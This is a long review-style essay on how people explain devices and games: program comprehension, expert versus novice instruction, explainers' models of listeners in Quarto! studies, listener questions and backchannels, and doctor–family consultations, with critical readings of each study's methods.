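The same split appears in software, where a person can read the entire mechanism and still not know what it is for. *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs* (Pennington, 1986) illustrates this with a 15-line program. The program reads a list of a company's clients and what each ordered this month. It calculates the average order across all clients and across only those who ordered something, then prints the second average.

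That description covers what the program accomplishes, but a reader could also describe the same lines as a sequence of steps. The program sets three counters to zero and then goes through the list of clients. For each client, it adds one to the number of clients and adds the order to a running total. If the order is zero, it also adds one to the number of inactive clients. At the end, it subtracts, divides, and prints a number.

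A description of a program's goals and a description of its steps each leave out information that the other gives. A programmer who knows only the goals can't tell whether the program goes through the list once or twice, while one who knows only the steps has to work out that the counting and adding serve to produce an average. Pennington makes the same point with a recipe for spaghetti carbonara, which a cook can describe by its goals (make the spaghetti, make the sauce, mix them) or by its steps (heat the water, start the noodles, grate the cheese). Pennington suggests that clear instructions are hard to write partly because whatever brings out one kind of relation tends to obscure another.

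Pennington found evidence that programmers organise what they know about a program by steps rather than by goals. In the experiment, 80 professional programmers studied very short programs and then decided whether particular lines had been in them. People recognise an item faster if they have just seen another item that they store with it in memory. A programmer who recognised a line faster after seeing its neighbour in the same loop had therefore probably grouped the two as steps, while one who recognised it faster after seeing a line with the same purpose elsewhere in the program had probably grouped them by goal.

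In a second study, 40 professionals read a longer program and then modified it. They too seemed to understand it first as a sequence of steps, but the results suggested that the task could change which kind of relation dominated their understanding later. So how someone organises a program in memory may depend on what they last had to do with it. A programmer who has just repaired a system might explain it differently from one who has just read the code.

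Terfloth and colleagues use a distinction from Pennington's work between a program model, which covers the code and the order in which it runs, and a domain model, which covers the real-world problem the code solves. They report that good comprehension required both models and frequent cross-referencing between them.

The line about inactive clients shows what cross-referencing adds. In the program model, a counter goes up by one whenever an order is zero. In the domain model, some clients bought nothing this month, and including them would lower the average. The link is the counter's purpose, which is to let the program leave those clients out. If four of ten clients ordered nothing and the other six ordered 60 items between them, the program should print 10. A programmer who has made the link can predict that without this line the program would print 6, with no error message. A programmer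 who knows the code and the business but hasn't linked them might well miss this error.

Most owners of toilets and zippers know what these things are for but can't say how they work. Beginners in programming often have the opposite problem. Terfloth and colleagues cite two studies of this. According to the older one, by Elliot Soloway, novices often learn to build code that works but struggle to understand why it is the right code for the job. In the other, a 2023 study by Maria Kallia, successful programmers explained code by tying its behaviour to the goal of the problem, while struggling students stayed with the details of the implementation. A person's explanation can therefore be accurate and thorough about the mechanism and still reveal a large gap in their understanding of its purpose.

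### Experts, beginners and a circuit

If good understanding links both models, an expert is the obvious person to explain a device. Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer (2001) tested this in *Bothered by abstraction* by comparing the instructions that experts and beginners gave novices for wiring an electronic circuit. The experts used more abstract and advanced statements and fewer concrete ones. For example, an expert might tell the novice to put the lamp and the switch in series, where a beginner would say which wire goes to which terminal.

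In a second study, Hinds and colleagues found that novices taught by beginners did better at the circuit they had been taught to wire, while those taught by experts did better when they moved on to a different circuit task. Which group explained better therefore depends on whether the listener needs to wire just that one circuit or others later.

Hinds and colleagues suggest that experts may find it hard to pass on their knowledge because of how they organise it, and especially because it is abstract. For an expert, "in series" is a single idea that covers several connections. The expert may no longer think of the connections one by one, and a novice who doesn't know the term can't work out from it what to connect. Experts also misjudge how difficult a task is for beginners, which can also lead them to give instructions that leave out details a novice needs.

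Explanations can differ in abstraction as well as in whether they describe Architecture or Relevance. "In series" and "the red wire goes to the left terminal" both describe how the circuit is put together, but the first is more abstract. An analysis that sorted the sentences only by Architecture and Relevance would score the two explainers the same, even though their listeners could do different things afterward.

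Professional explainers also sometimes confuse a device's structure with its function. Frederik, Sonneveld and de Vries (2011), in *Teaching and Learning the Nature of Technical Artifacts*, compared teachers' intuitive ideas about artifacts with philosophers' descriptions of them, and found that teachers had trouble separating the two. The study was small and exploratory, and the theory may be partly responsible, since trained coders also disagree about where the line falls. But the confusion is easy to recognise in ordinary explanations, such as "The speedometer has a sensor that measures the speed." This sounds like a description of structure because it mentions a part, but it identifies the part only by its function and doesn't explain how the sensor measures speed.

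### What a fluent explanation is worth

Words that name a part's function, such as "sensor", "filter" and "processor", let a person give a fluent, complete-sounding account of almost any device without knowing how it works. The account may even be true, but a listener who doesn't know the device can't tell how much the explainer understands, and the explainer may not be able to tell either. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a paper in the philosophy of science, argues that people's sense of understanding often doesn't match their actual understanding, and that this may be true of scientists too. Fluency is therefore weak evidence that an explainer knows the mechanism. A novice's difficulty in following an explanation is also weak evidence that the explainer is ignorant, since the explainer may be an expert who thinks in larger units than the novice does.

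A better check is the kind of question Rozenblit and Keil asked participants after they had finished explaining, one that people can answer only if they know how the parts work together. For example, someone who says of an ordinary toilet with a tank that "you press the handle and it flushes the water away" has given a fluent and correct explanation. The listener can then ask whether the toilet will still flush when the water supply is off. Someone who knows the mechanism will say it will flush once, because the tank is already full and needs the supply only to refill, while someone who doesn't will probably have to guess. The listener can check the answer by turning off the valve and pressing the handle.

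## How do explainers judge what the listener knows and wants?

A listener can test an explainer with a well-chosen question. The explainer has a harder job, because he must judge what the listener has understood while he is still talking. A nod may signal understanding, but people also nod to be polite or to hurry the explanation along.

The explainer's beliefs about the listener make up the partner model. Buhl, Fisher and Rohlfing (2024), in *Changes in Partner Models*, write that this model usually starts as a stereotype, which they call a global partner model. Early in the conversation, the explainer has little to go on except the listener's age, gender, profession and appearance, and their own experience with other people. As the listener talks and reacts, the explainer should replace the global model with a local one that fits this particular person. For example, a shop assistant explaining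 a phone to a man of 75 might first assume that he has never used a touchscreen. If he asks whether the phone takes two SIM cards, the assistant should reconsider that assumption.

Explainers may revise their beliefs about a listener and still be wrong, and it is much harder to study whether those beliefs are right than whether they change. Researchers can't observe an explainer's model of the listener (the partner model) directly, so they mostly ask explainers what they believed. To check whether those beliefs were correct, researchers also need to know what the listener actually knew or wanted.

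### Nine explainers and the people they expected to meet

Schaffer and colleagues interviewed nine students who had learned Quarto! for the study. In the first interview, before the explainer met the listener, the interviewer asked what the listener probably knew about board games and would find important or enjoyable about them. The explainer then explained Quarto! without the game in the room, while the researchers watched a live video feed and picked out promising moments, such as misunderstandings and corrections.

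Straight afterwards, the explainer answered the same questions again, plus some about Quarto! itself. The video recall interview that followed covered what the listener had known and needed in the chosen scenes. The nine explainers discussed 50 scenes between them: 15 from the start of the explanations, 24 from the middle and 11 from the end. In almost nine hours of interviews, the researchers coded 991 passages about the listener's knowledge or interests, marking each as Architecture or Relevance. They interviewed only the explainers, so the study shows what explainers believed about their listeners but can't show how often they were right.

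Before the meeting, the explainers expected listeners to be interested mainly in Relevance (107 passages, against 58 for Architecture). Eight of the nine thought the listener would care about winning, and most of those eight also mentioned strategy, good company or getting absorbed in a game. Yet they began their explanations with the pieces and the rules, although these expectations would presumably have led them to start with what makes Quarto! fun. When they talked about the opening scenes, they described listeners as interested in Architecture in 25 passages and in Relevance in only two.

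Schaffer and colleagues suspect that explainers skipped the purpose because they assumed listeners already knew what games are for. That may well be right, but the interview questions probably explain some of the contrast. The first interview was about board games in general, and people are unlikely to mention the pieces when asked what a stranger enjoys about board games. In the recall interviews, the researchers asked about "knowledge needs" instead, because explainers in the pilot studies had given only short answers to questions about interests. A listener who has never seen a game does need to know about its pieces. Schaffer and colleagues acknowledge that "interest" meant somewhat different things in the two interviews. The 107 passages therefore show that explainers had plenty of ideas about why people play games, but they are weaker evidence that explainers expected this listener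 to want strategy first and then ignored that expectation.

### How the explainers' beliefs developed

At the start, explainers judged what the listener knew from their own earlier guesses and from what they themselves had just said. By the end, they relied more on the listener's questions, remarks and summaries. They also came to think listeners knew more about Relevance. In the opening scenes, Relevance made up 19% of the passages about what listeners knew of Quarto!. This share rose to 27% in the middle scenes, 31% in the closing scenes and 37% in the interview right after the explanation.

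The explainers also kept track of what listeners lacked. Early on, they thought listeners had no clear idea of how the game looked and hadn't grasped the more complicated rules. Later, the gaps they named were turns, the conditions for winning, and the experience needed to know what to do in a given position.

According to Schaffer and colleagues, the explainers' early beliefs about what listeners knew matched the content of the explanations fairly well. This match may reflect good monitoring, but an explainer could also achieve it by assuming that the listener knows everything the explainer has said so far. Suppose an explainer has mentioned that some pieces are hollow and later reports that the listener knew this. He may have seen a sign of understanding, or he may just remember saying it. A partner model based only on that memory is a list of topics covered, and it would look accurate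 until the listener misunderstood something.

Schaffer and colleagues also report that explainers struggled to foresee what listeners would want to know about Relevance. Listeners asked how complicated the game was, how to use strategies and what the point of a rule was. One explainer recalled a listener asking why anyone would hand over a piece that lets the other player win. An explanation in the 2023 study turned towards Relevance over the same puzzle, possibly in the same conversation.

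The counts support this claim less clearly than the examples do. The coders separated interests that explainers had inferred from interests that listeners had expressed. In the recall interviews, listeners had expressed the interest in 21 of the 27 passages about Relevance (78%), but the share was similar for Architecture, at 85 of 118 (72%). The six remaining Relevance passages are better evidence that explainers have special difficulty with Relevance. Most of them were remarks about the game as a whole, which the coders had filed under both Architecture and Relevance, so explainers had inferred almost no interest specifically in Relevance.

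On either subject, then, explainers learned what listeners wanted mostly because listeners told them. This works with talkative listeners, but someone who is shy or too confused to form a question may get a generic explanation.

### Why explainers stopped

By the end, the explainers thought that listeners had understood most of the game. But they thought listeners still lacked a clear mental picture of the board and pieces (Architecture) and didn't really know how to behave in a particular situation, including what to watch for and in what order (Relevance).

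*Perception and Consideration of the Explainees' Needs for Satisfying Explanations*, a shorter account of the same interviews by Schaffer, Terfloth and colleagues, gives two reasons why explainers still felt that no more explanation was necessary. Explainers considered some points unimportant, and they thought the missing details of Architecture made no difference to whether the listener could play. They also thought that nobody could explain everything satisfactorily in the abstract, and that listeners would have to try out what they had learned.

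The first reason is convincing for the look of the game, since a listener will see the pieces as soon as someone opens the box. The gap probably existed only because the researchers had kept the box out of the room. The second reason is harder to accept, because the researchers had asked for an explanation that would give the listener a chance of winning, which requires knowing what to do in a given position. Practice surely helps, but explainers could probably have put some of what they left to practice into a sentence, such as "before you hand over a piece, look at every row that already has three".

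In the longer paper, Schaffer and colleagues write that many explainers noticed the gaps only when they watched the video. These explainers must have stopped for some other reason, perhaps because the listener had run out of questions, and judged the gaps acceptable afterwards. Only a few seem to have known about a gap and finished anyway. An explainer who decides that a gap doesn't matter is using a partner model, but one who notices the gap only on video didn't have an accurate partner model during the conversation. The interviewers had also asked explainers what the listener did not know yet, which invites people to find gaps.

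Explainers would not have solved this by waiting for questions. In the closing scenes, 27 of the 29 passages about listeners' interests concerned Architecture, mostly final questions about the pieces, but the gap that explainers considered important was in Relevance. Someone who has never played Quarto! can easily ask whether there are two tall, light, round, hollow pieces or just one, but will find it much harder to ask about a decision he doesn't know he will face.

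### Listeners whose interests the researchers had chosen

The interviews did not establish whether explainers judge their listeners correctly. *Do Explainers Perceive the Explainees' Specific Interests and Knowledge?* reports a follow-up experiment on this question with 65 participants. The explainers talked to confederates, trained members of the research team who posed as ordinary listeners. Each confederate openly showed interest in either Architecture or Relevance. Afterwards the explainers watched the recording of their conversation and, at six points, filled in a questionnaire about what the listener wanted and knew.

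The explainers' ratings of the listener's interests differed significantly depending on which interest the confederate had shown, and changed to some extent over the conversation. Their ratings of the listener's knowledge also differed between the two conditions and changed over the conversation. The researchers had decided in advance what each confederate would want, so the difference in the interest ratings means that explainers noticed a real difference between the confederates' interests.

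The test was fairly easy, though, because a confederate told to show interest in Relevance sends a much stronger signal than a real listener, who may want several things at once and may not know which matters most. The experiment shows that explainers notice an obvious interest, but it gives little evidence about whether they notice a faint one. It gives even less evidence about whether they can judge knowledge, because a confederate only acts as a learner and has no real growth in understanding to compare with the explainers' ratings.

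Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the dual nature*, describe a very similar experiment with 72 participants. Explainers recognised an interest in Relevance when the confederate showed one, but they credited listeners with the same interest in Architecture whether or not the confederate had shown it. Terfloth and colleagues conclude that explainers assume a baseline interest in Architecture.

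The two results are consistent if the difference in the experiment with 65 people came mainly from how explainers rated the interest in Relevance. But they shouldn't count as two independent confirmations, because the experiments come from the same research group and are so alike that some people may have taken part in both.

It is probably a mistake to assume that every listener wants to hear about Architecture, since half of the confederates were trying to convey a different interest. But listeners may need to hear about it anyway, because a person who asks only about strategy still can't use the answer without knowing the rules. An explainer may reasonably give a listener more than he asks for, but the questionnaires suggest that explainers believed, more or less, that listeners had asked for Architecture. This belief may be one reason why they kept talking mostly about Architecture even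 to listeners who wanted Relevance.

### What questions and summaries tell the explainer

If explainers learn about a listener mainly from what he says, listeners who say different things should leave different impressions. Buhl and colleagues tested this with 59 pairs, again using Quarto! without the board. Before and after the explanation, the explainer rated the listener from 1 to 7 on seven statements, including "is a real game expert", "likes playing games" and "is cooperative". The researchers counted the listener's contributions by type, such as factual questions, summaries, and paraphrases of what the explainer had said. The listeners asked 352 factual questions, or about six per conversation, and the conversations averaged five and a half minutes.

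After the conversation, the explainers rated their listeners as more cooperative, more interested in the explanation, and better able to contribute to it than they had before. The rating for game expertise rose from 3.4 to 4.3, but the test statistic printed for this item is too small for a rise of that size, so one of the figures may be a misprint. Five and a half minutes is too short to become a game expert, so the explainers must have revised their opinion of the person. Since most of the ratings rose together, they may also just have been pleased with how the conversation had gone.

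None of the 13 types of contribution correlated significantly with the rating of the listener's knowledge, although the researchers had predicted that listeners who asked factual questions or paraphrased the explainer would seem more knowledgeable. The strongest correlation was 0.22, for summaries. With 59 pairs, a correlation has to reach about 0.26 to be significant, so the study could have missed a weak link.

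This is weaker evidence of poor monitoring than it looks, because "is a real game expert" is a poor question for detecting whether explainers noticed that a listener understood. A good summary is about the clearest evidence of understanding a listener can give, but someone can summarise Quarto! perfectly without ever having played another game, and an explainer would be right to rate his expertise low. Buhl and colleagues admit that the item asked about a lasting characteristic rather than what the person had just learned. Asking "does he know that all four pieces must share a trait?" would be a fairer test.

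Some of the other ratings were correlated with what listeners said. Explainers rated listeners who asked factual questions, summarised or paraphrased as better able to contribute to an explanation, and those who asked for reassurance ("really?") as more interested in it. The evidence for these links is weak. The researchers tested 91 correlations and found six significant, when chance alone would produce four or five. They had predicted four of the six, which makes those four more credible, but three of them were no longer significant once the researchers took the explainers' earlier ratings into account. At most, the results are tentative evidence that explainers use what a listener says to judge how well the conversation is going, and they provide no evidence that explainers use it to judge what the listener knows.

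### The mistakes that explainers miss

Tutoring is a better setting for measuring accuracy, because a researcher can test the student and compare the result with the tutor's opinion. In 2004, Michelene Chi, Stephanie Siler and Heisawn Jeong studied whether tutors can monitor students' understanding accurately. According to Buhl and colleagues' summary of the findings, tutors did this poorly, especially those with little experience. They overestimated what their students knew and overlooked false beliefs. As a result, they did not expose these deficits and gave less of the feedback and help that could have corrected them.

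A false belief is harder to spot than a gap in knowledge. A listener who is used to chess might assume that the light pieces in Quarto! are his and the dark ones are his opponent's. He hears that there are 16 pieces, that each is tall or short and hollow or solid, and that four in a row with a shared trait win the game. All of this fits his assumption, so he nods. An explainer who is checking off topics will find nothing missing. The mistake comes out only if the listener says something odd, such as "do I choose a piece for you, or do I choose for myself?", or if the explainer asks him to describe a turn. One explainer in the interviews by Schaffer and colleagues said that players in such games have their own pieces and colours, so the assumption is a natural one.

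Online medical advisers have the same trouble. In *Diagnosis and repair?*, Jucks, Brummernhenrich and colleagues cite research on tutoring and expert advice which found that advisers generally don't notice how a layperson's understanding differs from correct knowledge. Even when they do, they tend to state the correct information without saying what was wrong with the layperson's idea. A listener who hears only the correct information may keep his old belief and add the new fact to it. For example, a player who thinks the light pieces are his, and hears that his opponent chooses the piece he will play, might conclude that the opponent chooses among the light ones.

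Buhl and colleagues list three reasons from earlier research why explanations often fail to fit the learner: explainers use their own knowledge as a guide to what others know, they don't look for evidence of what the listener has understood, and they have little attention to spare because explaining is itself demanding. The interviews with the nine explainers support the third reason, since explainers said several times that they had been too absorbed in explaining to focus on the listener's needs. Limited attention would also account for the gaps they noticed on video, when they no longer had to think of what to say next.

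Knowing a subject well can make it harder to judge what a listener knows. In a 1999 study, Pamela Hinds asked people to predict how long beginners would take to complete a task with a mobile phone. Experts underestimated the time, and their predictions were less accurate than those of people with moderate experience. This kind of test is useful because the predictions can be checked against measured times.

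### What changes when the explainer can see, or already knows

When the listener has a task to do, explainers can judge his understanding from his actions as well as his words and nods. In a 2004 experiment by Herbert Clark and Meredyth Krych, one person directed another in building Lego models. The pairs were much slower when the director couldn't see the builder's workspace. When the director could see it, the builder could hold a block over the place where he thought it belonged, and the director could say "yes" or correct him before he put it down. This let the director catch misunderstandings that the builder didn't know he had.

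Explainers in the Quarto! studies could not watch the listener handle the pieces, because there were none on the table. They may therefore have judged the listener's understanding less well than someone teaching the game at home, who can see a beginner reach for the wrong piece. The same applies to telephone helpline staff and to anyone who tells a colleague which menu to open without looking at the screen.

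Another remedy is to tell the explainer in advance what the listener knows. Matthias Nückles and Alexander Renkl led a German research project that tried this with computer experts who advised laypeople over the internet. *Improving Instructional Explanations in Netbased Communication Between Experts and Laypersons* (Wittwer, 2005) describes the set-up. The layperson asked questions about computers and the internet, and the expert had to explain the answers. They sat in separate rooms and exchanged written messages, with a delay between question and answer, so the expert had almost none of the cues available face to face.

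The researchers added a short online questionnaire in which laypeople rated their own computer knowledge. Across the experiments, they varied whether the expert saw the ratings and whether the ratings were correct. When experts saw correct ratings, laypeople learned more and needed to ask fewer follow-up questions.

In an experiment with 80 pairs, experts made specific adjustments to the individual layperson, but their explanations did not become easier to follow in general. These results count against the possibility that a form on the screen simply reminds experts that they are writing for a layperson, which might lead them to write more plainly for everyone. It seems that the experts could adapt all along but lacked the information they needed to do so.

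Self-ratings were good enough, which is somewhat surprising. People overestimate how well they understand zippers and toilets, and there is no reason to think they judge their grasp of computers any better. But it probably helps the expert a good deal to know whether "open your browser settings" will mean anything to a person, and the expert doesn't need to know exactly how much that person understands.

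In a further experiment, the researchers gave experts ratings of the layperson's knowledge that were deliberately too high or too low. The experts accepted the false ratings and pitched their explanations to match. They evidently didn't correct their picture of the layperson enough from the questions he sent, although a question often reveals a lot about the asker. This is probably the most direct evidence that explainers can keep a wrong picture of the listener despite clues from the listener that contradict it, though a few written lines offer fewer clues than a face.

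In this experiment, underestimating what the laypeople knew reduced their learning as much as overestimating it. Those whom the experts had overestimated more often asked questions that showed they hadn't understood the explanation, while those whom the experts had underestimated mainly asked for information that the explanation had left out. This suggests that an explainer who is unsure what a listener knows is no safer assuming that the listener knows very little.

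## How far does the listener change the explanation?

Explainers notice when a listener openly wants to know what a device is for, but they may not act on it. Someone explaining a board game, for example, can see that the listener wants to hear about strategy and still describe the board and pieces first, because that was the plan. To find out how much a listener can change an explanation, researchers have to control what the listener does and compare what explainers say.

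### Listeners who wanted the point of the game

Terfloth and colleagues varied the listener's apparent interest in an experiment with 72 participants. When the listener, a confederate, showed interest in Architecture, 28% of the explainers' utterances about Quarto! concerned Relevance. When the confederate showed interest in Relevance, the share was 40%. This is a sizeable shift, but about 60% of the utterances still concerned Architecture.

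The experiment had no neutral listener, so the comparison can't show which of the two groups changed what explainers would normally have said. The 2023 study of 20 conversations gives a rough benchmark, though the two studies may not have counted in quite the same way. Relevance made up 31% of the coded segments in that study, much closer to the 28% for listeners interested in Architecture than to the 40% for those interested in Relevance. This suggests that an interest in Relevance changed the explanation and an interest in Architecture mostly didn't, which would also fit the finding that explainers assume every listener is interested in Architecture.

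The percentages also don't show how the explainers reached 40%. Suppose an explanation had 72 remarks about Architecture (the pieces) and 28 about Relevance (strategy). The explainer could replace 12 Architecture remarks with Relevance remarks, or keep all 72 and add 20 about Relevance. Relevance would be about 40% of the explanation either way, but only the explainer who replaced remarks would be treating some of the Architecture as dispensable.

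Terfloth and colleagues also counted gestures. An iconic gesture depicts something, as when an explainer draws a circle in the air for a round piece. A pragmatic gesture marks or organises what the speaker is saying, such as a sweep of the hand from one side to the other for "either light or dark". Explainers used fewer iconic gestures with listeners interested in Architecture (8.7%) than with those interested in Relevance (13.7%). One would expect the reverse, since explainers use iconic gestures a lot when they describe the board and pieces. Pragmatic gestures were about equally common with both groups.

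This is hard to interpret. Explainers may have sketched the pieces with their hands to get to the strategy sooner. Or they may have used their hands to explain the strategy itself, since it is easier to show three pieces in a row with a gap at the end than to describe them. If the first guess is right, explainers used gestures to convey some of the Architecture to listeners interested in Relevance, and counting only utterances overstates the shift away from Architecture.

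### Why Architecture stayed in front

Terfloth and colleagues leave open two possible reasons why explainers kept to Architecture. They may have done so out of habit, following an intuition about how teaching should work, or because nobody can understand a technical artifact without Architecture.

Some evidence points to habit. In the 2023 interviews by Terfloth and colleagues, explainers nearly always attributed their opening talk about Architecture to their own plan. Lutz Terfloth, who led the later experiment, told TRR 318 that explainers adapted to listeners' reactions as long as this fit their plan. On this account, a listener can influence an explanation only within limits the explainer has already set.

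The other reading is plausible for Quarto! in particular, since advice on strategy is useless without the rules. The explainers were also told to prepare the listener to win, so they had to cover a good deal of Architecture, whatever the listener showed interest in.

Both readings may be true, since people could have picked up the habit by explaining things for which it works. A device that people can use without knowing its parts would help to tell the two readings apart. The father with the messaging app, for example, can send a message without knowing how the network routes it. If explainers still spent 60% of their time on Architecture when the listener only wanted to know what the app was good for, habit would be the better explanation.

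Even then, the share of utterances about Architecture would be a poor measure of how much Architecture a listener needs. Describing 16 pieces by four traits takes many words, while "don't hand over a piece that wins" takes few. Whether listeners need the Architecture depends on what they can do after hearing more or less of it, which a later experiment with 104 listeners examined.

### "Mhm" and a question

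The confederates showed an interest in one side of the game, but listeners can show interest in many ways, and some probably influence the explainer more than others. *Adaptive Explanations* (Fisher, 2025), a doctoral dissertation from Paderborn, looks more closely at what listeners say. A backchannel is a nod or a short response, such as "mhm", "yes" or "okay", that a listener gives without trying to take over as speaker. A substantive contribution adds content, such as a question about the game, a comparison with another game, a summary, or a restatement of the explainer's point.

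Lohmer and Kern give an example of a backchannel in *The role of interactive gestures in explanatory interactions*. An explainer describes the four-by-four board and says that there are holes in it. The listener says "mhm", and the explainer adds that there are sixteen holes and also sixteen pieces. The "mhm" shows that the listener is still following, or at least willing to hear more, but the explainer was probably about to say this anyway.

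A listener in Fisher's recordings asks whether the sixteen pieces are for both players. The explainer then has to address how the players share the pieces, and does so in more concrete detail. Such a question could also reveal that a listener wrongly thinks each player owns one colour, which an "mhm" would leave uncorrected.

A listener can add content and show understanding without changing the direction of the explanation. In another conversation, an explainer compares calling "Quarto!" with the call that players make in a different game. Before the explainer can name the game, the listener says "Uno". The explainer says "exactly" and finishes the sentence.

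Fisher counts contributions, each of which is one idea expressed by one speaker within one turn. Backchannels don't count. Repeating "a row of four" word for word counts as a non-substantive contribution, while rephrasing it as "so four next to each other" counts as a substantive one. The distinction is reasonable, because people can repeat words they don't understand. But it covers only what the listener adds, not how much the explainer changes the explanation as a result.

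In 64 conversations between ordinary participants, listeners made about 17 contributions each, of which about 14 were substantive. Factual questions were the most common, at around six per conversation, followed by remarks about the listener's own state of mind, such as feeling able to play now, and then restatements of what the explainer had said. The number of substantive contributions varied widely, with one listener making two and another making 43.

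These listeners raised 256 topics that the explainer had not yet mentioned, and explainers took up 83% of them, usually straight away. That is close to the result for the 51 explanations that Fisher had analysed earlier. The larger set also shows that listeners used a factual question to raise a topic 68% of the time. This makes the 83% weaker evidence that explainers adapt, because it is rude to ignore a question. If the listener asks how long a game takes, the explainer can answer "ten minutes at the most" and then go back to the plan.

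### What explainers did with a silent listener

Fisher and Katharina Rohlfing ran a second study to find out how listeners' contributions affect an explanation, by limiting them. In it, 41 explainers each explained Quarto! to one of three listeners trained to give only neutral backchannels. The listeners mostly did so, averaging one contribution per conversation. The table compares how explainers behaved with active and passive listeners.

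| Average per explanation | Active listeners (64 pairs) | Passive listeners (41 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Length in minutes | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Explainer's contributions | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| Share of the 69 topics that the explainer covered | 49% | 37% |
| Main topics the explainer opened | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| Further details | 13.0 | 7.4 |
| Explainer rephrasing own earlier points | 5.8 | 1.3 |
| Examples | 2.0 | 0.9 |
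| Checks on whether the listener was following | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The explainers made roughly seven contributions a minute in both studies, but with a passive listener they finished in less than half the time. They still covered roughly 26 topics instead of 34. They opened nearly as many main topics but gave far fewer details, and they hardly ever repeated anything. They also used about five different types of contribution instead of eight.

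The last row is a little surprising. Explainers asked about once per explanation if everything was clear, both with active listeners and with those who said nothing but "mhm". A careful explainer might ask the "mhm" listeners more often, because they give very little evidence of understanding. Conversations with them were shorter, so explainers did ask more often per minute, but the typical explainer seems to have checked once and then stopped.

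This is the best evidence in the dissertation that listeners affect what explainers say, and the effect is large, but it calls for some caution. The researchers compared two separate studies and don't describe assigning explainers to them at random. They had also told the ordinary listeners to take an active part, so the comparison is between people encouraged to speak and people told not to. Fisher and Rohlfing concede that the restrictions may have made the conversations feel unnatural. An explainer who faces an oddly unresponsive listener may stop early out of discomfort, whether or not a question would have led to more detail.

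Real backchannels can also be more informative than these. The trained listeners avoided signalling any change in their knowledge, because they already knew the game and would have had to fake it. An ordinary listener might say a long "ahh" when a rule finally makes sense, or a doubtful "okay" when it doesn't. Fisher transcribed the backchannels but did not analyse how they functioned, so the study can't show how much an explainer learns from a listener who reacts naturally but asks no questions.

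In a third study, four other trained listeners followed a script of questions, summaries, restatements and examples, and met 43 explainers. They spoke about as much as ordinary listeners (15.6 contributions against 17.3) and touched on a similar share of the topics (22% against 21%). The explanations lasted seven minutes and 44 seconds on average, longer than in either of the other studies. Fisher reports what these listeners said but not how the explainers' speech changed. Comparing the explainers in the second and third studies would have been the fairest test, because the listeners in both were trained and already knew Quarto!, so the main difference was whether they contributed.

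### Talkative listeners and talkative explainers

The pattern is less clear among the 64 ordinary pairs. Listeners who made more substantive contributions covered more topics themselves, and their non-substantive contributions did not significantly predict coverage. Fisher and Rohlfing treat this as support for their hypothesis, but it is close to true by definition, because a contribution has to concern the game to count as substantive. A listener who makes many of them will nearly always mention more of the game.

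In a model predicting the breadth of the explanation, measured by how many topics the two people covered between them, the number of contributions by the explainer accounted for about 60% of the variation. The number of substantive contributions by the listener did not improve the prediction enough to be kept in the model.

Listeners may seem unimportant here only because of how the analysis works. If a listener's questions broaden an explanation by getting the explainer to say more, the number of things the explainer says already includes the effect of those questions, so adding the questions as a second predictor will contribute little. We therefore can't tell from the result whether an explainer talked a lot because the listener asked good questions or would have talked a lot to anybody. Fisher and Rohlfing also suggest that the timing of contributions may matter as well as their number.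 For example, a question about who owns the pieces probably helps more before the explainer has described a turn than after.

### Doctors, children and parents

The game explanations took place in a laboratory, between strangers with nothing at stake. Fisher and co-authors also recorded 11 real consultations in which doctors explained an operation to children and their parents. Eight doctors, ten patients and 13 parents or other guardians took part, and the researchers gave them no instructions. The consultations lasted nine and a half minutes on average.

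The researchers divided the talk about the operation into monologue and dialogue. In a monologue, one person speaks and the others give backchannels at most. In a dialogue, at least two people take turns. On average, an explanation was 73.4% monologue and 26.6% dialogue, though the share of dialogue ranged from 9% to 42%.

The consultations typically began with a long monologue, which was the longest in eight of the 11. In ten, the doctor had begun to explain what the operation involved, or why it was necessary, before anyone else took a turn. Dialogue came mostly towards the end, although it could start at any time. Doctors were more likely to start the monologues, and patients and parents the dialogues.

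A listener who mostly speaks near the end can't do much to change what came before. But in these consultations, the dialogues returned to the main information about the operation that the monologues had already covered. Fisher and co-authors take this to mean that parents have to connect the information to what they already know before it becomes relevant to them. They may be right, but parents might also ask again because they missed something, and a doctor who needs their consent has reason to repeat the important parts anyway.

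The share of time spent in dialogue roughly indicates who was speaking, but it is a poor measure of how much parents influenced what they heard. At the end of one consultation, for example, the doctor asks whether there are any other questions. The boy says he has none, and his mother says that she understood it all too. This counts as dialogue because three people have taken turns, but the doctor has learned hardly more than from two nods.

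The recordings cover only 11 consultations from one clinic, so the exact percentages can't be generalized much to other explanations. Parents have to agree to the operation at the end of the consultation, which by itself would shift some of the dialogue there. The recordings are valuable mainly because the listeners took part in every conversation without being told to be active.

### Do active listeners learn more?

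A fuller explanation is not necessarily better. Fisher and Rohlfing measure an explanation's quality by the number of topics it covers, but they acknowledge Miller's point that good explanations are selective. A listener who hears 34 topics in five and a half minutes may understand Quarto! better than one who hears 26 in two and a half, or may just have more to remember. The papers on the game explanations report what people said, but not what listeners learned from it.

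*Explain with, rather than explain to* (Fisher, Rohlfing and colleagues, 2024) tested how much listeners learned in 20 pairs of English-speaking adults. One person in each pair had watched videos about 12 unusual tools, musical instruments, foods and animals a day or two earlier. The pairs discussed these both with and without the objects in front of them, and had four or five minutes each time. Afterwards, the listeners saw pictures, heard names and judged whether each name matched. They scored 80% on average, compared with about 50% for guessing.

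Every listener asked questions, from nine to 73 each, with an average of 29. The researchers sorted these into six types. Listeners most often asked labelling questions, which ask for a name ("What is that?"), and factual questions, which ask for information ("Where do they live?"). They also asked function questions, about what something does or how to use it.

Listeners asked roughly three questions about function when the objects were present and only one when they were absent. No other type of question differed significantly. In the Quarto! studies, the game was always out of sight during the explanation. People may ask less about what things are for when they can't see them, in which case the game's absence would have reduced listeners' interest in Relevance as well as increasing the talk about Architecture. This is only a possibility, because asking what an odd tool does isn't quite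 like asking about strategy.

Fisher and colleagues then checked whether people who asked more questions of a given type did better on the test. Of the 12 correlations (six question types in two conditions), only one was significant. People who asked more labelling questions while looking at the objects recognised more names, with a correlation of 0.60, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation for labelling questions was 0.35 without the objects. For factual questions, it was 0.26 with the objects and almost exactly zero without them.

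Fisher and colleagues favour the obvious interpretation, that it helps to hear a name while looking at the thing it belongs to. This makes sense for a test that uses pictures, but with only 20 people, the difference between 0.60 and 0.35 could well be chance. A sample this small would also miss most moderate correlations, so the study doesn't show that the other types of question are useless.

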